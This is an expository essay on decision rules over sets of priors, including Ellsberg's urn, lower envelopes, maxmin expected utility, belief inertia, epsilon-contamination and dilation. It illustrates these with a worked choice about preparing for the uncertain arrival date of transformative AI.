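# Lower Envelopes over Sets of Priors: Worst-Case Decision Rules and the Arrival Date of Transformative AI

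## Sets of probability distributions and the lowest expected value

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The standard method uses a number for how good each outcome is (its utility) and a probability distribution over the circumstances that determine the outcome. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products to get the option's expected utility, then picks the option with the highest. The probabilities are easy to find for dice or motor insurance, but much harder to find for an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. Well-informed people give quite different distributions for its arrival date, T.

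A decision-maker can keep several probability distributions instead of picking one. A prior is the distribution a person holds before considering some body of evidence, and a set of priors (or credal set) is a collection of them, with no weights to mark some as more credible than others. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected value under every prior in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Statisticians call this rule Gamma-maximin, and economists call it maxmin expected utility; a plainer name is "worst-case rule". Its recommendation depends on which priors are in the set and, less obviously, on how good the decision-maker considers each circumstance to be in itself.

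### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for keeping more than one distribution uses an example from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red to one that pays $100 if it is black, but most also prefer $100 on "black or yellow" to $100 on "red or yellow".

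No single distribution fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring red to black implies r > b, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies b + y > r + y, and so b > r. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954. Under that principle, a choice between two options should not depend on what they pay when both pay the same. The second pair of bets is the first pair with an extra $100 on yellow for each bet, so anyone who takes red in the first pair should take "red or yellow" in the second.

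A companion example has two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls, the other with 100 red and black balls in an unstated ratio. People tend to be indifferent between the colours within each urn, but most prefer to bet on the 50–50 urn, whichever colour wins. Many still prefer it when only 49 of its balls win, so their preference is more than a way to break a tie.

Ellsberg's evidence came from informal questioning, but the people he questioned knew the axioms well. Paul Samuelson followed them, Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully, and Howard Raiffa violated them but felt guilty. Savage, when Ellsberg last tested him, wanted to stand by choices that violated his own principle.

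Ellsberg's explanation was that a thoughtful person might do this because people respond to the quality of their information about how likely events are, as well as to the likelihoods themselves and the size of the payoffs. He called poor quality of this kind ambiguity, and said it depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of the information. Someone may judge black and yellow equally likely and still have very little confidence in that judgement. Ellsberg expected the results of research and development, among other things, to be ambiguous.

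Ellsberg also considered the obvious objection from a defender of Savage, that the person's best estimate already gives the bad possibilities their proper weight, so giving them more counts them twice. Ellsberg's imagined subject replies that he would act on his best estimate if the bet were for pennies, but that with more at stake he also wants to know how large a loss he could reasonably expect. This reply does not prove that the subject is rational, and Ellsberg did not claim that it did, but the behaviour is hard to dismiss as a mistake because people persist in it after someone has shown them the conflict with Savage's axioms.

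The urn is a good first example of a set of priors because the evidence clearly determines which priors belong in the set. The probability of red is 1/3, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the remaining probability. Ellsberg assigned a utility of 6 to winning and 0 to losing, which gives the following figures.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
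|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Red or yellow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The worst-case rule picks red in the first pair (a lowest expected value of 2 against 0) and "black or yellow" in the second (4 against 2), which is the common pattern. Comparing only the worst outcomes, without probabilities, would not produce this pattern, because all four bets can end in 0. The bets differ in their lowest expected values because exactly a third of the balls are known to be red.

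Ellsberg did not think options should be ranked by the minimum alone, since that would ignore any evidence for the best estimate. He proposed ranking them by ρ times the expected value under the best estimate plus (1 − ρ) times the lowest expected value, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures confidence in the estimate. With a best estimate of one third for each colour and ρ = 1/4, the bets in the table score 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4. If a sample from the urn then raises ρ to 3/4, the scores become 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4, so the order stays the same but the gap within each pair shrinks. Ellsberg's rule reduces to the worst-case rule when ρ = 0 and to ordinary expected utility when ρ = 1.

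### Lower and upper envelopes

Let f be a payoff, that is, a number for each circumstance that might obtain, and let E_P(f) be its expected value under the prior P. Then for a given set of priors:

lower(f) = the lowest value of E_P(f) as P runs over the set

upper(f) = the highest value of E_P(f) as P runs over the set

These are the lower envelope and the upper envelope of f. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* also uses these terms. If the expected values have no minimum, the lower envelope is their infimum, the greatest number that none of them falls below. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lower and upper envelopes of the payoff that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example, if the set consists of all priors that give "AI is near" a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, the lower probability of "near" is 0.1 and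 the upper probability is 0.5.

The lowest expected value depends only on the closed convex hull of the set of priors, which consists of the priors themselves, all mixtures of them, and all limits of such mixtures.

1. Mix two priors P and Q from the set, with weights w and 1 − w. The expected value of f under the mixture is w·E_P(f) + (1 − w)·E_Q(f). This is a weighted average of two numbers, so it cannot be below the smaller of them. Adding the mixture to the set therefore leaves lower(f) where it was.
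2. Take a sequence of priors in the set whose expected values converge, for every bounded payoff, to those of some further prior. Every term in the sequence is at least lower(f), hence so is the limit. Adding limits changes nothing either.
3. Two closed convex sets that differ must differ for some payoff. If one of them contains a prior P that the other lacks, a standard separation theorem supplies a payoff f for which E_P(f) is below every expected value that the other set allows.

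Two sets have the same lower envelope for every payoff exactly when they have the same closed convex hull. Peter Walley (1999) illustrated this in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* with two tosses of a fair coin. One person knows that the second toss either always copies the first or always reverses it, but not which. Another person has no idea how the tosses depend on each other. The first person's set of priors has two members and the second person's has infinitely many, yet both people have the same preferences among all bets on the tosses. In the same way, two forecasters who give "near" a probability of 10% and 50% respectively have the same effect on the worst-case rule as a crowd spread evenly between them. Walley added that the difference can matter once someone combines the set with other sets.

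Lower and upper probabilities contain less information than the set they come from, and this can change the lowest expected value when a payoff depends on more than two possibilities. In another of Walley's examples, a person judges that a football team is at least as likely not to win as to win, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The resulting lower and upper probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2 for a win, 1/4 and 1/2 for a draw, and 0 and 1/3 for a loss. A bet that pays 1 on a win and loses 1 on a draw has a lower envelope of 0 under the original judgements, since a win is at least as likely as a draw. Someone given only the six numbers would also have to allow the prior (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) for win, draw and loss, which lowers the envelope to −1/6. Information can be lost in the same way with arrival dates if a payoff distinguishes between this decade,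 the next, and everything later.

The upper envelope follows from the lower one, because upper(f) = −lower(−f). Reversing the sign of f reverses the sign of every expected value, so the highest becomes the lowest. For events, this means that the upper probability of "near" is 1 minus the lower probability of "far". Enrique Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, explains the relation through prices. The lower envelope of f is the highest price at which a cautious person would buy f, and the upper envelope is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Selling f for some price is the same transaction as buying −f for minus that price. Miranda's example is a game-show contestant who draws a ball worth €10,000 if green, €5,000 if red and nothing if black. If the contestant knows only that the urn has no black balls, the buying price is €5,000 and the selling price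 is €10,000.

For any f and g, lower(f + g) is at least lower(f) + lower(g). Under any one prior, the expected value of f + g is the expected value of f plus that of g, and these are at least lower(f) and lower(g). This includes the prior that gives f + g its lowest expected value, so the inequality holds. The two sides are equal when a single prior is the worst one for both f and g. If no prior is worst for both, the left side is larger, because holding f and g together is a hedge. Suppose the probability that AI is near ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. A ticket that pays 1 if AI is near then has a lower envelope of 0.1, and a ticket that pays 1 if AI is far has a lower envelope of 0.5. These add up to 0.6, but the two tickets together always pay 1, so their combined lower envelope is 1.

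The worst-case rule can select a hedge that is not the best option under any prior in the set. Matthias Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, considered six options and a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.70. The worst-case rule selects a safe payment of 2.35. The next-best option under this rule pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and has a lower envelope of 2.28. But at every probability of heads in the range, some other option has a higher expected value than the safe payment. Troffaes also pointed out that a lottery can beat the safe payment outright. The lottery gives the next-best option with probability 4/5, and an option that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads with probability 1/5. Its average payoff is 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Someone who uses the worst-case rule should therefore check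 whether they can randomise before settling for the safe payment.

### What Walley and Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

The properties above are more than convenient facts about minima. Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, contains a theorem that runs in the other direction. Suppose that a person attaches a number to every bounded payoff, and that the numbers obey three conditions:

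- the number for f is at least the worst value that f can take;
- multiplying f by a positive constant multiplies its number by the same constant;
- the number for f + g is at least the number for f plus the number for g.

If a person's buying prices for bets meet these conditions, the prices are the lower envelope of some set of priors, and only one such set is closed and convex. Walley calls such an assignment of prices a coherent lower prevision. The reasons for accepting the conditions come from trading. Someone whose prices violate them badly enough can end up paying more for a collection of bets than it could ever return. In milder violations, the person refuses to buy a bet at a price that their other buying prices imply they should accept. The theorem is about prices and does not establish that people should choose between two options by comparing their lower envelopes.

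In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in a journal in 1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences over acts satisfy five axioms if and only if the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of priors. An act assigns to each state of nature a lottery with stated odds. The set of priors is unique unless the person is indifferent between all acts. Three of the axioms are standard: the preferences form a complete and transitive ranking, they have no sudden jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two replace the independence axiom of expected utility.

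Under the independence axiom, if an act f is better than an act g, then a mixture of f with any third act h is better than the same mixture of g with h. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when h is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state, and called the weaker axiom certainty-independence. They added an axiom called uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either.

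Ellsberg's urn shows why the full independence axiom had to be dropped. A bet on black and a bet on yellow both have a lowest expected value of 0, so the worst-case rule ranks them equal. If a fair coin decides between them, the mixture wins half the time when the ball is black or yellow, so its expected value is 2 whatever the proportion in the urn. Under independence, mixing each of two equally good bets with the bet on yellow should leave them equally good, but mixing black with yellow gives a lowest expected value of 2, while mixing yellow with itself still gives 0. Mixing in a constant act provides no such hedge, because it adds the same amount in every state.

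The lotteries in this framework are convenient but not essential. In a paper finished in 1999, Emre Ozdenoren and colleagues gave axioms for the same rule in Savage's setting, where acts lead directly to outcomes. A more important limitation for forecasting is that the theorem infers the set from a person's choices. A cautious person and a bold one may have the same evidence about AI and still make choices that imply different sets, so the theorem does not determine which forecasts a decision-maker should include. Gilboa and Schmeidler noted another reading, in which the set consists of the possible distributions in a statistical problem. Under that reading, the worst-case rule is the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for cases where no prior is available.

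Several other rules also work with a set of priors:

- Regret: choose the option with the smallest worst-case expected shortfall from what the best option would have yielded.
- Maximality: reject an option only if some other option has higher expected value under every prior in the set.
- Hurwicz weighting: rank options by a fixed weighted average of their lowest and highest expected values. The economist Leonid Hurwicz put the idea forward in 1951, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts.

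### One choice, two tables

These rules lead to different choices even in a small decision problem about AI. Let "near" mean that T falls before some stated year, and "far" mean that it does not. The payoffs in Table 1 come from an example that Tom Davidson, who wrote a set of AI forecasts, gave in reply to a reviewer.

Table 1. The choice in gains

| | AI is near | AI is far |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 3 | 0 |
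| Do not prepare | 1 | 1 |

Table 2 has the same gaps between the options, but its entries are losses. Preparing gives a loss of 1 whether AI is near or far, while not preparing gives a loss of 3 if AI is near and 0 if it is far.

Table 2. The choice in losses

| | AI is near | AI is far |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | −1 | −1 |
| Do not prepare | −3 | 0 |

In both tables, preparing is better by 2 if AI is near and worse by 1 if AI is far. Table 2 is Table 1 with 4 subtracted from each entry in the "near" column and 1 from each entry in the "far" column.

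Let p be the probability of "near". With a single prior, preparing has expected value 3p in Table 1 and not preparing has 1. In Table 2 the values are −1 and −3p. In both tables, preparing is better when p is above 1/3. This number is the indifference threshold, the probability of early arrival at which the two options have equal expected value. The tables are therefore interchangeable for someone who maximises expected utility. They are also interchangeable under rules based on regret, because in both tables preparing leaves a regret of 1 if AI is far and not preparing leaves a regret of 2 if AI is near. The same is true under maximality, which depends only on the differences between the two options' payoffs.

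Now let p range over an interval, from a lower probability to an upper probability. In Table 1 the value of preparing, 3p, rises with p, so it is lowest at the lower probability. Not preparing yields 1 throughout. The worst-case rule therefore favours preparing only if

3 × (lower probability of "near") > 1, i.e. lower probability > 1/3.

In Table 2 preparing yields −1 throughout. The value of not preparing, −3p, falls as p rises, so it is lowest at the upper probability. The rule favours preparing if

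−1 > −3 × (upper probability of "near"), i.e. upper probability > 1/3.

With an interval from 0.1 to 0.5, the lowest expected value in Table 1 is 0.3 for preparing and 1 for not preparing, so not preparing is better under the worst-case rule. In Table 2 the values are −1 and −1.5, so preparing is better. The priors and everything the choice can affect are the same in both tables.

The worst-case rule has no built-in lean towards early or late dates. It uses the end of the interval that gives the lower expected value for the option whose payoff varies. In Table 1 this is the end where late arrival is most likely, since late arrival wastes the preparation, and in Table 2 it is the end where early arrival is most likely, since early arrival harms those who have not prepared. If we average the corresponding entries of the two tables, preparing pays 1 if AI arrives early and −0.5 if it arrives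 late, while not preparing pays −1 and 0.5. The rule then favours preparing if the midpoint of the interval exceeds 1/3.

Ellsberg's urn has the same structure. The extra $100 on yellow adds a constant to both bets in one column, and it reverses the choice just as the change of columns does here. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) was an early axiomatic study of rival rules for such tables, and Ellsberg's paper mentions Milnor's postulate that adding a constant to a column should not change the order of the options. Expected utility satisfies this postulate, but the worst-case rule violates it unless the set is too narrow to affect the choice, because certainty-independence is restricted to constant acts. Under the worst-case rule, adding the same amount to every entry of a table leaves the order of the options unchanged, but adding different amounts to different columns can change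 it.

Critics count this against the rule. Clemens Puppe and Karl Schlag (2006) reported, as a central objection to maximin over outcomes, that its choice depends on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. Someone deciding whether to prepare may find it odd that the answer depends on how pleasant a world with early AI would be, since neither option changes that. One can answer that a cautious person has more reason to want insurance against bad circumstances than against good ones, and that whether a circumstance is bad depends on the level of the payoffs in it, not on the gaps between them. I find nothing in the axioms that decides between the two views.

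Anyone who applies the worst-case rule to AI arrival dates has to state how good or bad early arrival would be in itself, which they would not have to do if they maximized expected utility.

### Two senses of "informative"

A set of priors can be too wide to be useful. In the extreme case the set is vacuous, meaning that the lower envelope of every payoff is its worst possible value. The worst-case rule then compares only worst outcomes, and the priors have no effect. A set that is not vacuous can still leave a decision open, so "informative" needs two senses, one for sets that are not vacuous and one for sets that settle the decision.

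A set of probability distributions is informative about a payoff if the payoff's lower envelope exceeds its worst outcome. Preparing in Table 1 has a worst outcome of 0, so the lower probability of "near" must be above 0 for the set to be informative about it. Not preparing in Table 2 has a worst outcome of −3, so the upper probability of "near" must be below 1.

A set is informative for a choice if its probability interval lies entirely on one side of the indifference threshold. The same option then has the higher expected value under every prior in the set, and the worst-case rule gives the same answer in both tables.

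| Probability of "near" | Table 1 | Table 2 | Informative about the varying payoff? | Informative for the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Do not prepare | Prepare | In neither table | No |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Do not prepare | Prepare | In both tables | No |
| 0 to 0.2 | Do not prepare | Do not prepare | In Table 2 only | Yes |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Prepare | Prepare | In both tables | Yes |

Without a qualifier, "informative" means that a set passes both tests. The test for a choice depends on both the stakes and the priors. If the cost of preparing in Table 2 rises from 1 to 1.8, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 0.6. The whole interval from 0.1 to 0.5 is then below the threshold, so the same set of priors that left the choice open at a cost of 1 now rules out preparing.

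## Allowing every date, and mixing a best guess with the unknown

The widest set of priors for the arrival date contains every probability distribution over T. One distribution in the set assigns probability 1 to transformative AI arriving next year, another to its arriving in the year 3000, and another to its never arriving. The set also contains all mixtures of these. It suits someone who thinks that nothing known so far favours or excludes any date.

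A single distribution is a poor way to express that state of mind, because the result depends on how one describes the unknown quantity. Suppose someone knows only that T lies between 1 and 100 years from now. If they treat equal spans of years as equally likely, the probability of arrival within 10 years is 1/11. If they instead use the speed 1/T, which lies between 0.01 and 1, and treat equal spans of speed as equally likely, the probability is 10/11. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* credits the general form of this argument to Jake Chandler (2014). The set of all distributions avoids the problem because it is the same on either scale. Seamus Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, reports that no other coherent model treats every relabelling of the possibilities alike.

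The lower envelope of a payoff f over this set is lower(f) = min f. No distribution can give f an expected value below the minimum of f, and the distribution that puts all its probability on the worst date gives exactly that minimum. This makes the set vacuous, so every event that is neither certain nor impossible has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

The expected arrival date can be anything from "now" to "never". Excluding "never" hardly narrows this range. A distribution that puts 99% on next year and 1% on a date ten million years away has a mean of about 100,000 years, and moving that date later raises the mean without limit.

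In Table 1 the worst outcome is 0 for preparing and 1 for not preparing, so the worst-case rule selects not preparing. In Table 2 the worst outcomes are −1 and −3, so it selects preparing. The size of the stakes barely matters. If the payoff in Table 1 from preparing for early AI were 3,000 instead of 3, the rule would still select not preparing, because the payoff from preparing would still be 0 if AI came late. In Table 2 the rule would select preparing even if it meant a certain loss of 2.9, because not preparing could lead to a loss of 3.

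Troffaes observed that the worst-case rule usually selects a single option even under complete ignorance, so a definite recommendation does not show that the priors contained any information. In both tables, maximality rules out neither option, and minimising the worst regret favours preparing.

### Belief inertia

If the set of priors starts with every distribution over arrival dates, evidence may not narrow the probability interval for a given year. Suppose that 2030 ends without transformative AI. This rules out the dates up to 2030 but leaves every distribution over the later ones. The probability of arrival in 2031 still ranges from 0 to 1, because the set contains a prior that assigned probability 1 to 2031 and another that assigned probability 1 to 2050.

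Indirect evidence does no better, as a short calculation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Let p be the prior probability of "near", and let E be some evidence whose probability is a if AI is near and b if AI is far, with neither equal to 0. Bayes' theorem gives

P(near | E) = a·p / (a·p + b·(1 − p)).

Suppose E is a test result nine times as likely if AI is near. A prior of 0.5 rises to 0.9, a prior of 0.1 rises to 0.5, and a prior of 0.01 rises to about 0.08. Every prior strictly between 0 and 1 moves up. But p can still take any value from 0 to 1, so the posterior can too. A posterior of 0.01, for example, comes from a prior of about 0.001. The advice from Tables 1 and 2 therefore does not change, and even a result a million times as likely if AI is near would not change it.

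Philosophers call this belief inertia. Isaac Levi noticed it in 1980, and a coin example from James M. Joyce (2010) has shaped the recent debate. In his example, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias tosses it a thousand times and sees 500 heads. Each of their priors moves towards one half, but for any number between 0 and 1, some prior still assigns that probability to heads on the next toss. Joyce accepted this result because he thought that learning requires prior opinions about how data should change one's beliefs, and that a person who is ignorant enough has none.

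Joyce also mentioned, without endorsing it, a repair that drops priors that rule out a whole range of biases and priors that start with a probability of heads close to 0 or 1. Aron Vallinder (2018), in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proved that this does not restore learning. Suppose the permitted starting probabilities of heads run from 0.1 to 0.9, and take a prior as firm as if its holder had already seen 6,500 tosses with 5,500 heads. Its probability of heads starts at about 0.85 and falls to 0.80 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. For any other value between 0.1 and 0.9, a firmer or weaker prior in the set will end there. Each prior would approach the truth after enough tosses, but the range of probabilities across the set never becomes narrower than the starting interval.

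Vallinder then argued that the coin is typical. Joyce wanted the set to contain all and only the priors compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence comes in, this requirement excludes very few priors, because familiar constraints, such as matching one's probability to a known chance, apply only once the chance is known. Any proposition that could be true or false therefore starts with an interval from 0 to 1, and it keeps that interval until the evidence logically entails the proposition or its negation. For arrival dates, this means that no amount of AI research could narrow the interval for "near" until AI either arrived or missed the deadline. Vallinder considered this unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree, since people do learn about the timing of events before they occur.

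Bradley replies that the vacuous set is the right model of complete ignorance and that we should expect inertia from it. The set includes priors that grow more confident of tails each time the coin lands heads, and a person who cannot exclude those has no basis for learning from the tosses. But Bradley adds that people are almost never so ignorant, and that some sets with an interval from 0 to 1 for the next toss do allow learning, provided they limit how resistant to evidence a prior may be. Susanna Rinard (2013) concluded instead that the vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief.

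Others would change how people update. One proposal discards any prior that gave the observed evidence too low a probability. Vallinder objects that the final set could then depend on the order the evidence arrived in, and that no priors might survive. *Evidentialism, inertia and imprecise probability* defends an older system by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, in which conditioning is a special case and inertia is much rarer. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that with inertia a person's beliefs can depend on whether they thought of a new possibility before or after getting the evidence.

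By the formula above, ordinary conditioning cannot narrow the interval when the set of priors is vacuous, and none of these replies gets around that. A decision-maker who wants to learn about T has to exclude some priors or use another updating rule.

### A best guess with a share for everything else

Many people who think about AI dates have a best guess, P0, and some distrust of it. Statisticians have a standard set of priors for this situation, which they call an epsilon-contamination class. Peter Huber used it in the study of methods that tolerate bad data, and James Berger brought it into the study of priors. Every member of the set has the form

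P = (1 − e)·P0 + e·Q,

where e is a fixed share between 0 and 1 and Q, the contamination, can be any distribution over T. In Berger and Berliner (1986), *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, e stands for the amount of error that one thinks possible in P0.

The lower envelope follows in two steps. Under any member of the set, the expected value of f is (1 − e)·E0(f) + e·E_Q(f), where E0 is the expected value under the best guess. Only the last term varies, and it is lowest when Q is certain of the worst date. Hence

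lower(f) = (1 − e)·E0(f) + e·min f

upper(f) = (1 − e)·E0(f) + e·max f.

For any event A that could happen or fail to happen, the probability interval runs from (1 − e)·P0(A) to (1 − e)·P0(A) + e, so its width is always e.

With e = 0 the worst-case rule becomes ordinary expected utility, and with e = 1 the set is vacuous. Ellsberg's weighting rule gives the same ranking if his confidence ρ equals 1 − e and his wider set contains every distribution. When a payoff f is bounded, its lower envelope exceeds its minimum by (1 − e)·(E0(f) − min f). So the set is informative about f if e is below 1 and the best guess gives some chance to a payoff above the minimum. Whether the set also settles a choice depends on the size of e.

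The indifference threshold in Tables 1 and 2 is 1/3. With P0(near) = 0.5, the lower probability of "near" is 0.5·(1 − e), which is above 1/3 when e is below 1/3. With P0(near) = 0.2, the upper probability is 0.2 + 0.8e, which is below 1/3 when e is below 1/6.

| Share e | Interval if P0(near) = 0.5 | Choice | Interval if P0(near) = 0.2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | Prepare | 0.18 to 0.28 | Do not prepare |
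| 0.25 | 0.375 to 0.625 | Prepare | 0.15 to 0.40 | Depends on the table |
| 0.4 | 0.30 to 0.70 | Depends on the table | 0.12 to 0.52 | Depends on the table |

For a general threshold c, a best guess above c tolerates any e below 1 − c/P0(near), and a best guess below c tolerates any e below (c − P0(near))/(1 − P0(near)). The two best guesses in the table are at similar distances from 1/3, yet 0.5 tolerates twice as much contamination as 0.2. This is because contamination can lower a probability by at most e·P0 but raise it by up to e·(1 − P0), so it can raise a small probability by more than it can lower it.

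The effect is strongest for events that are very unlikely under the best guess. The upper probability of any possible event is at least e. If someone gives arrival this year a one-in-a-million chance and sets e at 0.05, their upper probability for it is about 5%. Almost all of that 5% comes from e, so when early arrival brings losses, as in Table 2, the work that went into the one-in-a-million estimate has almost no effect on the decision.

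### Payoffs with no lower limit

The formula for the lower envelope contains min f, and some natural payoffs have no minimum. Suppose the payoff falls by 1 for every year without transformative AI, so that it equals −T. A contaminating distribution that puts all its probability on arrival in n years contributes −e·n to the expected payoff. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000,000, this contribution is −1,000, and n can grow without limit. The lower envelope is therefore minus infinity for every positive e, however good the evidence for P0.

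The worst-case rule then cannot rank options. A policy that halves the loss from waiting has a payoff of −T/2 instead of −T. It is better for every arrival date after the present, but both policies have a lower envelope of minus infinity, so the rule treats them as equal. Troffaes avoided the problem by defining payoffs as bounded functions, and Walley's theorem about lower envelopes also concerns bounded payoffs.

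A bound can come from the structure of the payoffs. If the decision-maker discounts future costs at 3% a year, a cost of 1 per year adds up to about 33 even if AI never arrives, so the payoff cannot fall below about −33. A bound that an analyst simply picks is more troublesome. Suppose a precaution costs 1 for certain, while going without it means an expected loss of 0.5 under the best guess and a loss of M at worst. With e = 0.01, the lowest expected value of going without is −(0.495 + 0.01·M). Under the worst-case rule, the precaution is better once M exceeds 50.5. If the analyst sets M to 1,000, that choice settles the decision, and the best guess has almost no further influence.

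The loss from a contamination depends on how extreme Q may be, so it also makes sense to restrict Q. Berger and Berliner studied sets in which the contaminations, or the resulting priors, must have a single peak, and Sivaganesan and Berger calculated the ranges of probabilities after updating when the contaminations must have one. This restriction can make a large difference. Let "near" mean within 10 years, and let P0 peak at 20 years with P0(near) = 0.2. If a contamination's density rises to the same peak and then falls, the second 10 years must have at least as much weight as the first 10, so "near" gets at most half. The upper probability of "near" falls from 0.2 + 0.8e to 0.2 + 0.3e, and the choice now holds for any e below 4/9 instead of 1/6. However, requiring a single peak does not give a bound for −T, because a contamination can still spread its weight over an arbitrarily long future.

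### When the expected date passes

A set built around a best guess can learn, but the interval does not always shrink. Let B be the evidence that AI has not arrived by some date, and let A be arrival in the ten years after that date. Conditioning a member of the set on B gives

P(A | B) = [(1 − e)·P0(A and B) + e·Q(A and B)] / [(1 − e)·P0(B) + e·Q(B)].

This is lowest when Q is certain that AI arrives after the ten years, because Q then adds e to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. It is highest when Q is certain of A, because Q then adds e to both. The interval runs

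from (1 − e)·P0(A and B) / [(1 − e)·P0(B) + e]

to [(1 − e)·P0(A and B) + e] / [(1 − e)·P0(B) + e].

These are the same bounds as for a new contamination class around P0(A | B), with e replaced by the larger share e / [(1 − e)·P0(B) + e]. The less probable the evidence B was under the best guess, the larger this share is.

Suppose a forecaster gave 90% to arrival by the date in question and split the remaining 10% equally between the next ten years and everything later. Then P0(B) = 0.1 and P0(A and B) = 0.05. With e = 0.1, the lower probability of A given B is 0.045/0.19, or about 0.24, and the upper probability is 0.145/0.19, or about 0.76. The contamination's share of the total weight has risen from 0.10 to 0.53.

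| P0(B), with P0(A given B) = 0.5 and e = 0.1 | Share after conditioning | Interval for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.04 to 0.96 |

If A is taken as "near" in Tables 1 and 2, preparing is better under every prior in the first two rows, while in the last two the better choice depends on the prior. The interval can widen even when the best guess never changes. Suppose the best guess gives AI a 5% chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived. The chance of arrival within the next ten years is then always about 40%. With e = 0.1, the interval is 0.36 to 0.46 at first, but after twenty years without arrival it is 0.31 to 0.54, which includes the threshold of 1/3.

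This widening seems reasonable. A forecaster who was 90% sure of something that did not happen deserves less trust, and the wider set allows for priors that predicted better. But contamination classes can also widen after evidence that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose P0(near) = 0.5, e = 0.3, and someone tosses a coin that is fair and independent of AI under P0. Before the toss, the probability of "near" ranges from 0.35 to 0.65. After either heads or tails, it ranges from 0.27 to 0.73, because Q may link the coin to the arrival date in any way. In Table 1, the lowest expected value of preparing drops from 1.05 to 0.81, below the value of 1 from not preparing. The decision-maker knows before the toss that either result will reverse the choice.

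*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) defines dilation as the widening of an interval whatever the outcome. It shows that a contamination class dilates when the two events are close enough to independent under P0, where e determines how close they must be. Dilation conflicts with the usual Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision. A date passing without AI's arrival is not a case of dilation, because the other possible observation, that AI has already arrived, would have removed the uncertainty.

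Dilation depends on the set's shape, not its size. Wasserman and Seidenfeld found that, among sets centred on a uniform distribution, only the density-ratio class is immune. Each prior in this class is the best guess P0 with every date's probability multiplied by some factor, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The factors can vary between dates, but the largest is at most k times the smallest. With k = 1.5, a best guess of 0.5 becomes the interval 0.4 to 0.6, and the result of an irrelevant coin toss doesn't change that interval. No event can have more than k times its probability under P0, so an expected loss that is finite under P0 is finite under every prior in the set, even if the payoff has no lower limit.

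However, a density-ratio class does not protect against gaps in the best guess. Any date that P0 excludes remains excluded, and the interval does not widen after P0 has predicted badly. This class suits someone who thinks P0 covers the right dates but weights them somewhat wrongly. Someone who fears that the model behind P0 has left something out has more reason to use contamination and accept its dilation.

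### Choosing the share

One could in principle estimate e from a record of past forecasts by measuring how often events fell where forecasters had put almost no probability. Transformative AI has no such record, and an estimate based on other technologies would depend on which ones counted as comparable. Berger and Berliner also studied choosing the prior in the set under which the data were most probable. This gives little help for an event that has not yet happened, because "no arrival yet" is most probable under any Q that puts all its weight on the future, however it spreads that weight across future dates.

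Working backwards from the decision is more promising. Lavine's *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (1987) quotes Berger's view that a statistical answer is good only if every reasonable prior and model would give approximately the same one. In the examples above, a person with a best guess of 0.5 needs to know only whether e is below 1/3. If that person thinks there is perhaps a one in ten chance that their whole picture of AI progress is mistaken, they can prepare without refining that figure. With a best guess of 0.2, the limit is 1/6, which is closer to their one in ten.

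Critics can still say that e is as arbitrary as a single prior. If no evidence favours 0.5 over 0.45 as the probability of early arrival, none favours e = 0.10 over e = 0.12 either. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay in defence of imprecise beliefs, concedes that the exact boundaries of any set are arbitrary. It replies that having to make some choices arbitrarily does not mean having to make all of them that way, and that an interval requires less invention than a point. Vallinder's argument challenges this reply. Refusing to go beyond the evidence at all leads to e = 1, which makes learning impossible. Anyone who accepts a smaller e has gone beyond the evidence, as the defender of a single prior does. Bradley faces the same objection over the limit on stubborn priors and answers that such a number can express how much risk of error a person will accept in forming beliefs, so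 two people with the same evidence may reasonably choose different numbers.

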